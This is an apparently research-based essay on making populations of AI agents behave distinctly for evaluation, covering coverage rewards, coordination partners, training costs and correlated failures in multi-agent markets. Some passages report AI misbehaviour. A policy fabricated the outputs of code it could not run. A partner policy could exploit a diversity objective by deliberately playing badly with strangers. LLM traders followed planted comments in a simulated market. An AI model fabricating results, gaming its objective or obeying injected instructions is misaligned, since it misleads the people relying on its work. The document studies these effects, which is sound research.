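RePPO's members apparently did not fail on different problems. Hedayatian and colleagues took eight answers from each of the five members in a population and counted the problems that at least one of the 40 answers got right. On Qwen3, this was 71.5% of problems with RePPO and 71.3% with separate seeds. On Granite, the figures were 79.1% and 79.3%. If RePPO's members had failed on different problems, the population should have solved more problems in total than a set of near-copies with about the same accuracy.

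The prompted populations did no better than the base model on Qwen3. They solved between 68.8% and 69.4% of the problems, while the base model with no style instruction solved 69.4% when it also had 40 attempts.

These totals don't show which problems each member solved, so we can't calculate an exact failure correlation from them. But they fit a limitation Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge, that their policies differed "mostly in presentation rather than in strategy". In one problem, two boys and six girls sit in a row, and the boys must sit together. All five Qwen3 members treated the boys as a single unit and multiplied the same two numbers. Their answers differed in format, using numbered lists, plain prose or code. Strategies did differ on some problems, such as a triangle problem where four members used Heron's formula and the fifth worked out the height.

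One Qwen3 member put Python code in 92% of its solutions, almost always after it had already solved the problem in words. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, which was correct only about half the time. The policy had learned exactly the behavior that was rewarded. Similarly, if a company rewarded its 20 sellers for using different vocabulary, they could all still end up with the same bargaining strategy.

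### Rewarding a population for what it solves together

Training can instead reward the population for the cases that its members cover between them. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* does this without measuring style or behaviour. Five policies each give one answer to the same problem. If $m$ of the five are right, training picks one of the right answers at random and reinforces it with a weight of $1 - m/5$. The weight is 0.8 when only one policy is right and 0 when all five are. A policy is therefore reinforced most for solving problems that the others miss.

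The table compares this with five answers from a single policy trained on the same reward, and includes RePPO's results for reference. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how often at least one answer would be right if failures were independent.

| Task | Source of the five answers | Average accuracy | At least one right | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (Qwen3) | Separate seeds | 42.3% | 58.9% | 94% |
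| Maths (Qwen3) | RePPO | 41.3% | 58.8% | 93% |
| Small Sudoku puzzles | One policy | 40.9% | 74.2% | 93% |
| Small Sudoku puzzles | Five policies trained for coverage | 34.6% | 80.3% | 88% |
| Knights and knaves | One policy | 56.8% | 90.6% | 98% |
| Knights and knaves | Five policies trained for coverage | 39.8% | 93.2% | 92% |
| Arithmetic | One policy | 93.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | Five policies trained for coverage | 32.5% | 99.7% | 89% |

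The tasks shouldn't be compared with one another, because the maths problems vary much more in difficulty than the Sudoku puzzles do. Within each task, though, training for coverage made the policies' failures close to independent or negatively correlated. In arithmetic, where the policies had to combine three digits into a valid sum, failures were negatively correlated because the policies had specialised in different operations, so the five together solved more problems than independent policies would. On Sudoku, only 6.0% of the puzzles were solved by all five policies, while 44.0% were solved by exactly one.

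Five policies trained independently also solved fewer Sudoku puzzles between them than the five trained together, given the same total amount of training. However, each independent policy had only a fifth of the training steps, which could account for some of the difference.

But most of the individual policies became worse. An arithmetic policy in a population was right about a third of the time, while a single policy trained alone was right 93% of the time. Even with five tries at each Sudoku puzzle, the best member of each population solved only 46% to 48%, compared with about 74% for the single policy. The members were slightly more accurate than the single policy on a set of school maths word problems, but they also overlapped the most there.

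A company could adapt this reward by crediting a seller for exposing a mistake that no other seller exposed. This would probably produce specialists, such as a seller that is very good at negotiating delivery charges but careless about everything else. Such sellers might be useful for finding flaws, but they would be a poor way to estimate how much the buying agent saves in an ordinary negotiation.

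### Earlier methods for building varied partners

Researchers studying zero-shot coordination, or cooperation with unknown partners, have worked on the same problem for longer. They usually build a population of partners, train a new agent (the cooperator) with them, and then test it with partners it hasn't encountered. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new way of building the population with three methods from 2021 to 2023.

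The oldest of these is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues used to produce their Overcooked partners at three skill levels. But it does nothing to make the training runs differ, and a half-trained copy usually has the same habits as the finished policy and carries them out less well.

Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) trains all the partners together and adds a bonus for variety. If $\bar\pi$ is the average of the $K$ partners' action probabilities in a given situation, the bonus is proportional to its entropy $H(\bar\pi)$, which is high when the population as a whole spreads its choices evenly. This entropy has two parts:

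$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\pi_k) + \mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K).$$

The first part measures how random each partner is, and the second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the partners disagree. Only disagreement makes the partners distinct. Suppose two sellers can either concede or hold their price. If one always concedes and the other always holds, their average is an even split. But two identical sellers that each toss a coin every round to decide have the same average, so they get the same bonus.

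CoMeDi avoids this by looking at results instead of actions. It trains partners one at a time and penalises each new partner for succeeding with the existing ones. Let $J(\pi,\pi')$ be the score when $\pi$ and $\pi'$ play together, and let $\pi_{j^*}$ be the existing partner with which the newcomer does best. The newcomer maximises

$$J(\pi,\pi) - 0.25\,J(\pi,\pi_{j^*}) + J_{\text{MP}}(\pi,\pi_{j^*}).$$

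Alice and Bob's letter game illustrates the effect of the first two terms. Suppose the existing pair uses the code 1-A, 2-B, 3-C, 4-D, and every new pair scores 1 with itself. A new pair with the same code also scores 1 with the old pair, for a total of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. A new pair that swaps two letters scores 0 with the old pair, for a total of 1. A new pair that changes all four letters scores -1 with the old pair, for a total of 1.25. The penalty therefore favours conventions that conflict with the existing one.

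A policy could also exploit the objective by playing normally with its own copy and playing badly whenever it detects a different partner. The last term, called mixed play, guards against this. The new policy starts a game with the existing partner, and at a random moment a copy of the new policy replaces that partner. Only the reward after the switch counts, so the new policy has to play well from situations it reached with the other partner.

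CoMeDi doesn't transfer directly to the 20 sellers, because sellers don't play each other. The nearest equivalent would be to penalise a new seller if the buying strategy that works best against an existing seller also works against the new one.

### Writing partners as programs

PopGen has a language model write more descriptions of partners than it needs, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and estimate how likely each one is. A second request narrows these to the best and most varied set. The model then writes each partner as a Python program. Another model checks whether the program's play matches its description, and a third suggests corrections, for up to five attempts.

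Teiletche and colleagues trained cooperators with each kind of population in four games, then tested them with four hand-written partners per game that no cooperator had played with before. Each table cell gives a cooperator's average score across the four partners, followed by its score with its worst partner.

| Training partners | Meeting at a landmark | Gathering food | Hunting | Overcooked |
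|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen programs | 1.70 / 1.41 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 1.59 / 1.33 | 120.9 / 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 / 1.40 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 1.02 / 0.64 | 86.3 / 11.2 |
| MEP | 1.45 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 33.8 / 2.3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 1.27 / 1.07 | 40.5 / 0.0 |
| Separate seeds | 1.01 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 1.21 / 1.04 | 63.4 / 0.0 |

PopGen did best in every column, but its lead over CoMeDi in the landmark game and in Overcooked is smaller than the variation between runs. In Overcooked the ranking also depended on the partner. With a partner that loaded the pot and started it cooking, PopGen's cooperator scored 341 and CoMeDi's scored 81. With a partner that only fetched dishes and served, PopGen's scored 53 and CoMeDi's scored 141. The test may also favour PopGen slightly, since the unfamiliar partners were simple programs like the ones its cooperators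 had trained with.

The zeros in the last two rows show what can happen when a population lacks a behaviour. In Overcooked, all 20 policies from separate seeds spent most of their time carrying onions, and almost none ever served a soup. Cooperators trained with them had no incentive to learn to carry onions, so they scored zero with partners that only served.

Policies trained independently can still duplicate some behaviours and miss others by chance. In the landmark game, two players have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks, and each self-play policy came to favour one. Teiletche and colleagues found that four policies from separate seeds covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and describe this as a collapse. But four policies that each picked a landmark at random would cover $4(1 - 0.75^4) = 2.7$ on average, so the seeds seem to have been about as independent as they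 could be. The risk of chance gaps is a reason to choose a small population deliberately.

Teiletche and colleagues also tested how much duplicate partners help in training. They trained each Overcooked cooperator with eight partners, but varied how many of the eight were different. When one or two programs were copied to fill all eight places, every cooperator scored about 0 with at least one of the unfamiliar partners. With three or more different programs, the average score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. The average score over all partners stopped improving after four different programs.

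However, different descriptions don't guarantee different behaviour. Teiletche and colleagues built agents from the same descriptions in three ways and used a model to judge how often each agent followed its description. Programs did so in 66% of test episodes, a language model prompted to play the part did so in 49%, and a network trained on a reward that a language model had written did so in 43%. The prompted model was the best of the three at hunting (93%) and the worst at the landmark game (33%), so an evaluator has to check each task separately.

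### Varying the situations as well

The populations described so far all trained and played in fixed settings. Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the partners and the environment together in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). They trained several self-play partners on a stream of randomly generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late copies of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. They then trained a cooperator with these partners, also in constantly changing kitchens. The cooperator also had to predict what would happen next, which forced it to anticipate its partner's moves.

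In a simple foraging game, two agents earn a reward by standing on the same goal. Agents trained with varied partners but fixed goal locations failed when the goals moved. Agents trained alone with varied goal locations coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the locations were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and varied locations.

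In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues' cooperators did better on average with unfamiliar partners than all the earlier methods in five standard kitchens, even though the earlier population methods had trained in those kitchens and the new cooperators hadn't. In 100 new kitchens, the methods trained in a single kitchen failed altogether. In a separate study, 73 people played one round with each of six kinds of agent. The new cooperators earned the highest scores, and people rated them more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. This human study is stronger evidence than PopGen's tests with scripted partners, though it covers only two kitchens and short games.

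The two studies report different results for the older methods in Overcooked, where PopGen's versions of them often scored zero. One likely reason is that PopGen's cooperators trained for 4 million steps there, while Zhang and colleagues trained each of theirs for 3 billion. With more training, the older methods might have closed some of the gap to PopGen.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners in each population differed in their choice of actions. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the "disagreement" part of MEP's bonus, which is 0 when all partners choose actions with the same probabilities.

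| Partner population | Average difference | Most similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Zhang and colleagues' partners | 0.299 | 0.089 |

The population that produced the best cooperators had the lowest average difference, which suggests that more disagreement over individual actions isn't always more useful. It doesn't show that variety among partners is useless, because the new cooperators also had varied kitchens and the prediction task. The table also shows that an average can hide near-copies. MEP's population was more varied than most on average, but in one kitchen two of its eight partners were almost identical.

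For the company, the equivalent of new kitchens would be new parts, price ranges and delivery terms. Two sellers may bargain the same way over a standard order and differ only when the buyer asks for half the parts now and half in March.

### A checklist for distinct policies

The company could call its 20 sellers distinct if they pass four checks. None of the studies above reports all four for its population.

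1. Every seller is good enough at the job. The company should set a minimum standard before it measures variety, for example that a seller closes most deals with a plain, reasonable buyer and never goes below its floor price. Hedayatian and colleagues discarded any policy that scored below 10% of the best one, and had to raise this to 25% for a four-legged robot. Without the filter, some older methods looked far more varied than RePPO on that robot. Many of their policies were standing almost still with different legs in the air.

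2. The sellers behave differently on a measure that their training didn't reward. Useful measures for sellers include how fast they concede, when they walk away and what they do after a threat. The company should report the most similar pair as well as the average, and repeat the measurement on orders that the sellers never practised.

3. What works on one seller doesn't automatically work on the others. For partners that play together, Ni and colleagues divide two pairs' combined score after they swap partners by their combined score in self-play. If $J_{AB}$ is the score when the first player from pair A plays with the second player from pair B, the similarity of the two pairs is

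$$\frac{J_{AB} + J_{BA}}{J_{AA} + J_{BB}}.$$

In the letter game, two pairs with the same code have a similarity of 1, and the two pairs whose codes differ in two letters have a similarity of 0. A high similarity can also mean that both pairs adapt well to strangers, so interpreting it also requires the behaviour measures. For sellers, the company can train a buyer against each one, then test every buyer against every seller. If the buyer trained on seller A does just as well against seller B, the two sellers are the same opponent for this purpose.

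4. The sellers fail on different cases. The company should test this on cases that played no part in training, and compare the phi values with those of a population that differs only by seed and has a similar failure rate. It can also calculate the overlap between two sellers' failures, which is the number of cases that both fail divided by the number that at least one fails. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* applies the same formula, called the Jaccard similarity, to the problems that each policy solves. For sellers that usually succeed, failures are more informative. If two sellers each fail 20 of 100 cases and share 12 of them, the overlap is 82% for their successes but only 43% for their failures.

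## What does each way cost?

Prompting is cheaper for a test that the company runs only a few times, and training is cheaper once the sellers have taken part in thousands of negotiations. At late-2026 prices, computing for 20 sellers can cost less than $1,000 either way, so staff time may matter more. The amount of evidence the company gets for its money also depends on how correlated the sellers' failures are.

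### The break-even point

Let $c_P$ be the cost of one negotiation with a prompted seller, $c_S$ the cost of one with a trained seller, and $T$ the cost of training one policy. Writing a persona costs almost nothing, so $x$ negotiations cost $c_P x$ with prompted sellers and $NT + c_S x$ with $N$ trained ones. The two are equal at

$$x^* = \frac{NT}{c_P - c_S}.$$

Training is cheaper beyond $x^*$ negotiations. If $c_P$ is no higher than $c_S$, it is never cheaper. The buying agent costs the same to run either way, so it doesn't affect the break-even point.

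Teiletche and colleagues measured how long each approach took, averaged over several games. Training a neural network to play one described partner took 2,879 seconds, and each game with it took 11.7 seconds. A prompted language model needed no training, but each game took 110.1 seconds because the model had to choose every move. The network therefore made up for its training time after $2{,}879/(110.1 - 11.7) \approx 29$ games. A program took 8.1 seconds to write and 9.8 seconds per game, so it was faster than the prompted model from the first game.

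### The 20 sellers at November 2026 prices

Developers charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose a seller's persona and private facts take up 1,000 tokens. The buyer sends ten messages of 100 tokens, and the seller answers each with 200. The model rereads the conversation before every reply, so it reads 24,500 tokens in total and writes 2,000. Only 3,800 of the tokens it reads are new, and developers charge much less for repeated text that they have stored.

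According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. With the discount for repeated text, one negotiation costs about $0.126. A test in which each of the 20 sellers negotiates 100 times would cost $253.

To train the sellers instead, the company could rent an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports prices from about $2 to $12 an hour and a market median near $3.39. If each seller is an adapter on a base model of about two billion weights and practises as much as each language-model adapter that Hedayatian and colleagues trained, it makes 1,024 attempts in each of 100 rounds, or 102,400 practice negotiations.

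If a second small model plays the buyer, the two sides generate about 307 million tokens. At an assumed 10,000 tokens a second, with many negotiations running at once, generating them takes 8.5 hours. Updating the weights might take about three more hours. Twelve hours per seller would cost $41, or $814 for all 20. Each negotiation in the test would then cost about $0.0002 in GPU time.

| Model playing the prompted sellers | Cost of one negotiation | Cost of 2,000 negotiations | Negotiations before training is cheaper |
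|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.126 | $253 | 6,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.032 | $63 | 26,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0017 | $3 | 550,000 |

The price for Luna, the cheapest of the three, comes from a slightly earlier version of OpenAI's list. A company that would otherwise use Astra recovers the cost of training during its fourth run of the test, while one that would otherwise use Luna needs 275 runs. So unless a company runs the test hundreds of times, training saves money only if the test needs an expensive model, and the first thing to check is whether a cheap model plays the sellers well enough.

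These results are sensitive to several assumptions:

- **Reasoning.** If Astra writes 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each reply, a negotiation costs $0.53 and the break-even point falls to about 1,550, less than one run of the test. Limiting the reasoning to save money can backfire. In Özkan's flight-booking task, a Qwen model that had too few tokens for its reasoning failed to give a usable response in 91% of cases.
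- **The practice buyer.** If Astra played the buyer during training, it would add about $8,700 per seller. Even Luna would add about $119, nearly three times the cost of the GPU time. Training is cheap only if the practice partner is also a small model or a program.
- **GPU prices.** IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, lists $5.97 an hour for H100s that customers reserve from Amazon. At that price, training costs $1,433 and the break-even point with Astra is about 11,400 negotiations.
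- **Idle time.** The $0.0002 assumes a busy GPU. If the GPU handles one negotiation at a time and writes 200 tokens a second, the seller's replies alone take ten seconds and cost $0.009, more than five times the price of using Luna.

Recent price changes have favoured prompting over training. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand GPUs had sold out.

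### Other ways to train

Fine-tuning through a model's developer would spare the company from renting GPUs, but OpenAI has closed that service to new users. Existing customers pay $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for its smaller version, and OpenAI is phasing out both models. So a company that wants trained sellers will probably need a model whose weights it can download.

Adapters save memory as well as training time. Hedayatian and colleagues' adapters for Qwen3-1.7B each have 34.9 million weights, which take up about 70 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Twenty adapters and the base model fit in about 5 gigabytes, while 20 full copies of the model would need 68 gigabytes. One GPU can hold all 20 sellers and switch between them, so the company doesn't need to rent a separate machine for each.

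Pretraining every seller separately costs much more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, and an H100 might perform 400 trillion operations a second in practice. A model with one billion weights would need about 83 hours for 20 billion tokens, costing about $280. But developers now often train even small models on trillions of tokens. One trillion would take about 4,200 hours and cost $14,000 per seller, or more than $280,000 for 20 sellers. Separate pretraining avoids the shared base model that made failures so similar in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, but using existing models from several developers also avoids it, without this expense.

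Policies for simulated games are much smaller, and most of the compute goes to running the simulator. Hedayatian and colleagues trained 32 walking and running policies in 2.05 billion simulator steps, or 64 million each. Each policy used a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and 2,048 copies of the environment ran in parallel. The simulation would take 34 minutes at a million steps a second and 57 hours at 10,000. Fast simulators that run on GPUs make large trained populations practical in games, but they don't help with sellers who bargain in English, because a language model still has to write every message.

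### Cost per effective agent

A cheap population isn't good value if its members fail together. Solving the earlier formula for the effective number of agents shows how many agents it takes to be worth $m$ independent ones at a correlation of $\rho$:

$$N = \frac{m(1-\rho)}{1-m\rho}.$$

The formula works only if $m\rho$ is below 1. Otherwise the target is out of reach, however many agents the company adds.

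| Correlation | Agents needed for 2 effective | For 3 effective | For 4 effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 21 | impossible |
| 0.8 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

At a correlation of 0.2, the company needs three more sellers to go from two effective agents to three, and ten more to go from three to four. Past a certain point, it is better to spend money on making the sellers less alike than on adding more.

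The failures of the five different doctors that Qwen played in Coburn and colleagues' experiment had a correlation of about 0.65. If the prompted sellers' failures are just as correlated, twenty sellers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. The $253 test with Astra would then cost about $169 per effective agent, and adding personas would never raise the number of effective agents above 1.54. If trained sellers' failures had a correlation of 0.2, six sellers would be equivalent to three independent ones. Training six costs $244, or about $81 per effective agent.

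However, nobody has measured a correlation of 0.2 for trained sellers. If the six were adapters that differed only by random seed, their correlation might be 0.8, which would make them equivalent to 1.2 independent sellers, at $203 per independent seller. Models from different developers are an intermediate option and need no training. At a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel of judges, six of them are equivalent to two independent models.

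The formula assumes that all pairs of sellers are equally correlated and that all sellers are equally useful. Neither assumption holds in real populations. For example, a seller that exposes a serious flaw is more useful than several that make the average slightly more precise, even if its other failures overlap with theirs.

Adding policies can also make each one worse if the training budget is fixed. When Hedayatian and colleagues increased a population of simulated humanoids from 32 to 64, each policy got half as much training. The average reward fell from 6,200 to 5,522, while the effective number of behaviours only rose from 6.3 to 7.0.

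### Asking the model to be different

Before paying for training, the company should try telling the model to avoid the obvious answer. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026). The models wrote short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, 150 answers to each of 12 prompts. The ordinary instruction asked for a novel and appropriate answer, and the divergence instruction also asked for the answer to "stand out from other responses that might be generated for this same task".

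The extra sentence increased token use by about 10%. The average embedding distance between answers rose by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model, and automatic quality scores rose by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. When the answers to each prompt were grouped into themes by their embeddings, about 18 answers written with the divergence instruction covered the themes as evenly, on average, as all 150 ordinary ones.

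Ibrahim and colleagues also tried two more expensive methods. In the first, the model names five broad directions for the task and then writes a fifth of its answers in each. In the second, it writes a complete set of answers, then rewrites each one to differ from two others. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. All three rows include the divergence instruction.

| Method | Tokens used, relative to ordinary answers | Increase in average distance |
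|---|---|---|
| Divergence instruction alone | 1.1 times | 0.04 |
| Five planned directions | 1.61 times | 0.17 |
| Rewriting to differ from two others | 3.71 times | 0.17 |

Planning the directions in advance produced about as much variety as rewriting and used less than half the tokens. The company could do this planning once, when the model writes the personas. For example, the model might name five approaches to bargaining and write four sellers for each, which would add only a few cents to the bill. Repeating the divergence instruction in every negotiation might add about $25 to the $253 cost of the test, if the 10% increase carries over.

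The study used creative tasks and measured differences in meaning rather than in failures, so it doesn't show that the instruction would make sellers fail on different cases. The instruction is still a baseline for more expensive methods. If a trained population's failures are just as correlated as those of sellers written with this instruction, the company has paid for training without gaining any more independence.

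If the company already knows which decision it wants to vary, it can save more by asking for the whole distribution of choices at once, as Özkan did. This can take just one request per scenario, whether there are 40 characters or 4,000. The sellers would still need a model or a program to negotiate.

### Costs that aren't on the computing bill

The main hidden drawback of small policies is that they may not be good enough. Reinforcement learning can make a small model more reliable without teaching it much that is new. In Hedayatian and colleagues' maths experiments, separate training runs raised Qwen3's accuracy on a single attempt from 32% to 42%, but the share of problems it could solve in 40 attempts rose only from 69% to 71%. Granite's share rose more, from 70% to 79%, partly because it learned to finish its answers properly.

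A small seller might likewise learn to hold its price without learning to handle a complaint about a scratched casing. This can spoil the test by giving a buying agent credit for a good deal when the seller misunderstood the offer. The capability a seller needs depends on the task. A small model can be better at a narrow job it has trained for, as shown by the small buyer that reached far more deals than GPT-5.4 with an unyielding seller. Before training 20 sellers, the company should train one and test it on the strangest questions from its real negotiations.

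Each trained policy also needs its own quality check, because a population's average can be good even when one member is bad. Accuracy fell slightly in Hedayatian and colleagues' diverse populations, and a single member of each population caused most of the drop. In the Qwen3 population, that member was the one that invented the output of its own code.

Programs need checking too. Teiletche and colleagues had a language model draft each program and revise it up to four times. The share of episodes in which a program followed its description rose from 57% to 80% in the situations used to guide the revisions, but only from 57% to 66% in new situations. The company should therefore check its sellers on negotiations that weren't used to build them. If someone reads ten transcripts per seller at five minutes each, checking all 20 sellers takes almost 17 hours, and that time could easily cost more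 than the GPUs.

The company also has to check prompted sellers, since a model may not follow its persona. But they all run on the same model, so the company has to test their English and arithmetic only once.

Someone also has to build the practice negotiations, design the reward and fix training runs that go wrong. If this work costs $10,000 in salaries, the break-even point with Astra rises from 6,500 negotiations to about 86,000.

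If the task changes, for example because the company begins to negotiate delivery dates, trained sellers may need another $814 of training and a new round of checks, while prompted sellers need another sentence or two in their instructions. Training saves money only if the company passes the break-even point before the next such change. But trained sellers stay available as long as the company keeps their weights. A developer can withdraw the model that prompted sellers run on, and the company could then no longer test next year's buying agent against the same sellers.

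### Which option suits which test?

The number of interactions affects cost most when the same population also trains the focal agent. Teiletche and colleagues' cooperators trained for 4 million steps in Overcooked and 80 million in the hunting game. Suppose a prompted partner reads 500 tokens and writes ten at every step. Without discounts, Astra would cost $17,600 for Overcooked and $352,000 for the hunting game, while Luna would cost $220 and $4,400. Programs and small networks can play that many steps for very little money.

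| Kind of test | Best value | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few runs in open-ended language | Prompted personas with planned directions, preferably on models from several developers | No training, and the sellers can handle unexpected questions |
| A search for flaws before release | Prompted personas from an automated search | The search can adapt to each new agent |
| Tens of thousands of negotiations under stable rules | Adapters on a small model, if they pass the quality checks | Each extra negotiation costs very little |
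| Games with a fixed set of moves, and millions of steps | Small trained networks or programs | Calling a language model at every step is slow and expensive |
| Negotiations where only the price decisions matter | Programs, with a cheap model to write the messages | The decisions are cheap to run and easy to inspect |

The case for adapters is the least certain of these, because it depends on a failure correlation that nobody has measured for trained negotiators. The company could train three sellers for about $122 in GPU time and run them on its 100 fixed cases alongside three prompted sellers. If both groups' failures are equally correlated, the only reason to train the other 17 would be to save on model fees.

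## Which test population fits if the deployed agents are near-copies too?

A varied population suits a test of how one agent copes with unfamiliar partners. A test of what happens when thousands of agents act at once needs a population whose agents are as correlated with each other as the deployed agents will be, even if that means using near-copies.

The two tests can produce very different results for the same model. He and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models, compared with 37% in self-play. The 89% figure is the better forecast for a game against a mixture of models, and the 37% figure is better for a game in which GPT-5-mini plays every role.

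Suppose 1,000 manufacturers now use buying agents built on the same model. Each week, each agent has a 5% chance of misreading the news as a sign of a shortage and ordering a year's supply of parts. As before, let the whole group behave as one agent with probability $c$, so $c$ is also the correlation between any two agents.

| Correlation $c$ | Average panic orders per week | Standard deviation | Weeks in which all 1,000 agents order |
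|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 | practically none |
| 0.05 | 50 | 49 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 120 | 1 in 67 |

The average is the same in every row, but a supplier that can easily handle 50 extra orders may not survive 1,000. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the evaluator builds a varied population with a correlation of 0.05, the evaluator will estimate that a surge that large happens about once in eight years, when it would really happen about three times in four years. So a varied population, though useful for finding one agent's flaws, would lead the evaluator to underestimate the risk here.

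### Simulated financial markets

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how similarly seven language models trade. Each model responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. The researchers then removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained. The rest, called the residual, reflects how the model reacts to everything else.

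Ross and colleagues estimated that the variance of the traders' average residual could not fall below 0.010, however many traders took part, compared with 0.021 for a single model. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between traders' residuals, so averaging any number of such traders would reduce the variance no more than averaging 2.1 independent ones.

More capable models were more correlated with each other. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, together with whether both models came from the same company, explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs. Sharing a company made no significant difference by itself, and Ross and colleagues report that two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. This agrees with the studies of benchmark questions, but the 21 pairs come from only seven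 models, and at most four pairs can have shared a company. Weak models may look less correlated partly because their answers are noisier.

The second experiment put language models into a simulated market for one asset. The market ran for 100 rounds, and the asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. The other traders bought and sold at random. When the language models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the market grew.

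Ross and colleagues then gave every language model eight comments per round that claimed the asset was overvalued by 25% to 30% and told the model to trade on the lower estimate. With these comments, the price moved further from the true value as the models' share grew. When all the traders were language models, the average error was five to seven times what random traders produced. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this experiment, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With neutral comments, all three always traded in the right direction.

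This is good evidence that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. It is weaker evidence that better models make riskier systems, because three models are too few to show that capability was the cause. Each market also contained only one language model, so the experiment did not compare more correlated traders with less correlated ones. Because the comments included instructions on how to trade, some of the damage may have come from the models following those instructions rather than from mistaken reasoning.

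Correlation can also come from sources other than the models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates agents that manage people's investments. The agents follow mathematical rules instead of running on language models, and their correlations come partly from Ross and colleagues' estimates, so the results don't independently confirm Ross and colleagues' study. When a fault affected only one provider's model, prices fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it served 10%.

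But market-wide sell-offs came mainly from automatic rules that sold assets when volatility rose or losses passed a threshold, and they did not get worse as more agents relied on the same model. Varying the settings of these rules, spreading trades over time and limiting how much the agents could trade at once reduced the worst sell-offs by 63%, while spreading the agents across more providers changed them by only 0.2%. A test that copies the mix of models but gives every agent different rules could therefore understate the danger.

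Agents can also become correlated by watching one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that using different models doesn't prevent this kind of herding. It describes mixed evidence on whether AI agents herd. Agents instructed to maximise profit did start copying the crowd when it was profitable, but they didn't take most of those opportunities.

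### Why the size of the group matters

Even if 1,000 copies are worth only about two independent agents, a test with two agents may not be enough when the agents interact, because each one reacts to what the others have done.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues showed this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider group. Even so, the whole population usually settles on one word.

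To simulate large populations with little compute, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to pick each word given each possible memory. With two words and up to five remembered rounds, there are 1,365 possible memories. They did this for four models and 11 pairs of words, then ran each population of 24 copies 1,000 times.

Sometimes the group exaggerated a preference that individual agents already had. In other cases, agents with no initial preference nearly always settled on the same word, or the group settled on the word that individuals liked less. The group's choice also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents had nearly identical preferences across all four models.

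Larger groups were more predictable. The table shows how often copies of GPT-4o settled on "African" rather than "White", though single agents were neutral between the two.

| Number of agents | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome. In a large one, luck averages out, and small regularities in how the model reacts to its memories take over, such as returning to one word slightly more readily after a mismatch. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents with memory $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ the probability that an agent with memory $i$ ends up with memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. In a very large population, the shares follow

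$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

This equation has no random element, so the same starting point always leads to the same outcome. Populations became this predictable at sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

No single group size is therefore large enough for every test. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed it. Similarly, ten buying agents in a procurement test might settle on either of two standard delivery terms, even though 1,000 would always settle on the more expensive one. Flint and colleagues studied only groups of identical models in a very simple game, and mixed groups may behave differently.

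### When copies help and when they get in each other's way

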